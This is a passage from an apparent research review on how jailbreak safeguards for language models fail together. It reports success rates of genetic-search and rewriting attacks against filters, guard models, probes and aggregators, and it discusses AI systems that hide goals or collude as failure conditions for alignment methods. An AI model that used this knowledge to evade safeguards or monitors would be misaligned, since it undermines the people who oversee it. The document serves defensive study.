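Nobody was trying to get past Yang's safeguards. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, studied jailbreaks with an attacker who adapts to the defence. They protected two small open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat, with seven safeguards:

- two filters that look for statistically unusual text
- a guard model that classifies requests and answers
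- two probes, simple classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity
- a prompt that primes the model to refuse
- an aggregator that has the model answer several scrambled copies of a request and follows the majority

The main attack was a genetic search, which repeatedly recombines sentences and keeps the prompts that work best. Alotaibi and colleagues ran it on 100 harmful requests, separately against each safeguard, and repeated everything three times with different random seeds. They distinguish three quantities that researchers could easily confuse:

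| Question | Procedure | Result on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past both safeguards? | Attack each safeguard separately | Correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs without the guard model |
| Do both safeguards fail on the same prompt? | Give every safeguard the same 800 prompts | Correlations from 0.02 to 1.00 |
| Does the assembled stack fail? | Attack the whole stack | 57.3% of attacks succeed against the six safeguards other than the guard model |

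Alotaibi and colleagues also attacked Vicuna with no safeguard, which gives a baseline for judging whether the correlations in the first row are high. Pairs of these runs that differed only in their seeds had correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. Five safeguard pairs exceeded this average, by at most 0.026. The three baseline values spanned 0.094, so these differences were too small to detect in this test. Most of the correlation comes from the requests. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded without safeguards lowered the average correlation of the 15 safeguard pairs from 0.585 to 0.171.

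This doesn't mean that the safeguards fail independently, since a correlation of 0.6 is far from zero. The second row also suggests that the pairs resemble the unprotected model because most of the safeguards hardly did anything. Four of the seven let the model's own answer through for at least 770 of the 800 prompts. One filter and one probe blocked no answers, so their correlation was exactly 1 with each other and with having no safeguard.

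The number of prompts a safeguard blocks can also be misleading. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

Alotaibi and colleagues also attacked four pairs of safeguards as assembled stacks, which completes the four cells for each pair. The additive interactions were all between 0 and +0.013, with a margin of error of about 0.10 if the searches are independent, and the correlations were 0.53 to 0.65. In Yang's study, the rules and the Opus judge had an interaction of +0.773 and a correlation near zero. The interaction was near zero for the four pairs because those safeguards stopped few attacks, and large for Yang's pair because each safeguard caught most of the dangerous actions.

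Alotaibi and colleagues used the separate tests to predict the attack success rate against the whole stack, taking the share of requests on which every safeguard had failed when attacked alone. They then compared this prediction with the measured rate. Without the guard model, the predicted rate was 47.3% and the measured rate was 57.3%. On Llama-2, the predicted rate was 1.3% and the measured rate was 6.3%. The researchers attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards that separate tests can't detect.

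The prediction was seven to nine points too low for the four real pairs, but luck in the search could explain much of that error. With no safeguard, a single search succeeds on 74% of requests, while two separate searches both succeed on only about 67%, given the correlation of 0.620. The same method would therefore predict about 67% for a stack of two safeguards that do nothing, seven points below the actual 74%.

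The gap in false refusals mentioned earlier (60% predicted, 83% measured) is cleaner evidence of such interactions, because it doesn't involve a search. Of the 100 harmless prompts, the assembled stack refused 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. The priming prompt and the aggregator change how the model answers, so they can also change the probes' inputs. The identity for the interaction assumes that no safeguard changes another's inputs, so it doesn't cover such safeguards.

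Yang's comparison with this work refers to an earlier version of the paper, which reported positive correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 for 15 pairs and presented them as evidence that the safeguards don't compound. That version had no baseline from repeated attacks on the unprotected model, and separate searches could share the same random numbers, so some of them repeated each other.

The result for the six-safeguard stack reversed between versions. The earlier attack found no prompt that got past the stack, although the separate tests had predicted 19% success. The reversal does not affect Yang's own counts, but the claim that the judges reproduce the earlier correlations is now weak. The two studies also measure different things, because Yang gave every safeguard the same inputs and the earlier correlations came from separate attacks.

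### When attackers adapt to each cell

The size of a safeguard's effect can depend almost entirely on the attack. Alotaibi and colleagues tested the filter for unlikely text and the guard model on Vicuna with four kinds of attack. These are the success rates:

| Attack | No safeguard | Filter | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful request, unchanged | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| One fixed string of odd text added to every request | 32% | 0% | 0% |
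| Genetic search against each safeguard | 74% | 72% | 3% |
| Rewriting by a language model against each safeguard | 22% | 24% | 19% |

The filter stops every attack that uses the odd text and almost none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search. The guard model lowers the success rate by 71 points against the genetic search but by only three against the language model that rewrites requests. The rewriting attack got past the guard with far fewer attempts, trying a median of 24 prompts per request compared with 720 for the genetic search.

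Potential outcomes need an extra argument to describe this. Let $Y_i(ab,s)$ be the outcome for request $i$ in cell $ab$ when the attacker uses prompt $s$. A fixed test uses the same prompt, $s_0$, in every cell, and A's effect with B off is

$$\bar Y(10,s_0)-\bar Y(00,s_0)$$

In an adaptive test, the attacker searches for a prompt in each cell. Write $s_{10}$ for the prompt found with A on and $s_{00}$ for the one found with no mitigation. The effect is then

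$$\bar Y(10,s_{10})-\bar Y(00,s_{00})=\big[\bar Y(10,s_{00})-\bar Y(00,s_{00})\big]+\big[\bar Y(10,s_{10})-\bar Y(10,s_{00})\big]$$

The first bracket is the mitigation's effect on prompts written for the undefended system. The second is the success the attacker recovers by adapting. All three rates for the aggregator come from one replicate. Turning on the aggregator cut the success rate of prompts from the undefended search from 76% to 54%. Prompts from a search against the aggregator succeeded 60% of the time. The total effect of −16 points is therefore −22 from the aggregator and +6 from adaptation.

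Both tests estimate causal effects. A fixed set, like the recorded sessions replayed in the control-room study, suits a developer who expects attackers to reuse known attacks. An adaptive test suits a developer who expects attackers to probe the system and change their approach. Random assignment of requests to cells can justify either estimate, but in the adaptive test the search method and its budget are part of the treatment, so the developer should give the attacker the same budget in every cell.

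Alotaibi and colleagues didn't quite do this. They started each defended search from prompts that the undefended search had found, then continued searching. The defended cells therefore received more search effort. This can make a useless safeguard look slightly harmful and a useful one look weaker than it is.

The interaction equals the covariance of misses only for a fixed set of prompts. When the attacker adapts, the four failure rates come from four different sets of prompts, so there is no single set on which to count joint misses.

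A low joint miss rate also offers less protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. The rules and the Opus judge together missed 1.3% of dangerous actions. If an attacker could try 100 versions of an action, each with an independent chance of getting through at that rate, at least one would succeed about 72% of the time. For the two judges, with a joint miss rate of 5.2%, the figure is over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a system may lock out an attacker who fails repeatedly, but an attacker who learns from failures could succeed more often than this calculation suggests. Yang therefore warns against treating two equivalent layers as protection against someone who searches for inputs that both miss.

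### Shared failure modes of alignment methods

The same concern applies to methods for training AI systems to behave safely, but there are no joint miss rates for them. Dung and Mai instead compare seven alignment methods theoretically, asking which of seven conditions could make each one fail. The conditions include AI systems that hide their real goals from early in training, systems that collude with each other, and tasks whose results are as hard to evaluate as they are to produce.

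Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current practice, but they share almost all of these weaknesses. All three depend on correct evaluation of the model's outputs. They also start from a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and perhaps some bad tendencies, in earlier training.

Dung and Mai consider a different pair more promising. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter a system's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that debate could expose a deceptive system but is vulnerable to collusion, while the reverse is true of representation engineering. According to their assessments of the individual methods, however, both could fail if a system behaves well in training but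 generalises badly to new situations.

This is an argument about where to look for correlated failures, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Counting the failure modes that two methods share doesn't estimate the covariance between their failures. Dung and Mai use "failure mode" to mean a condition with a non-negligible chance of causing failure, so two methods can share one and still rarely fail together. Two methods can also fail together for a reason that isn't on the list.

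Measuring one would be expensive, because each experimental unit is a training run. Researchers also can't create some of the listed conditions at will, such as a sudden jump in capabilities.
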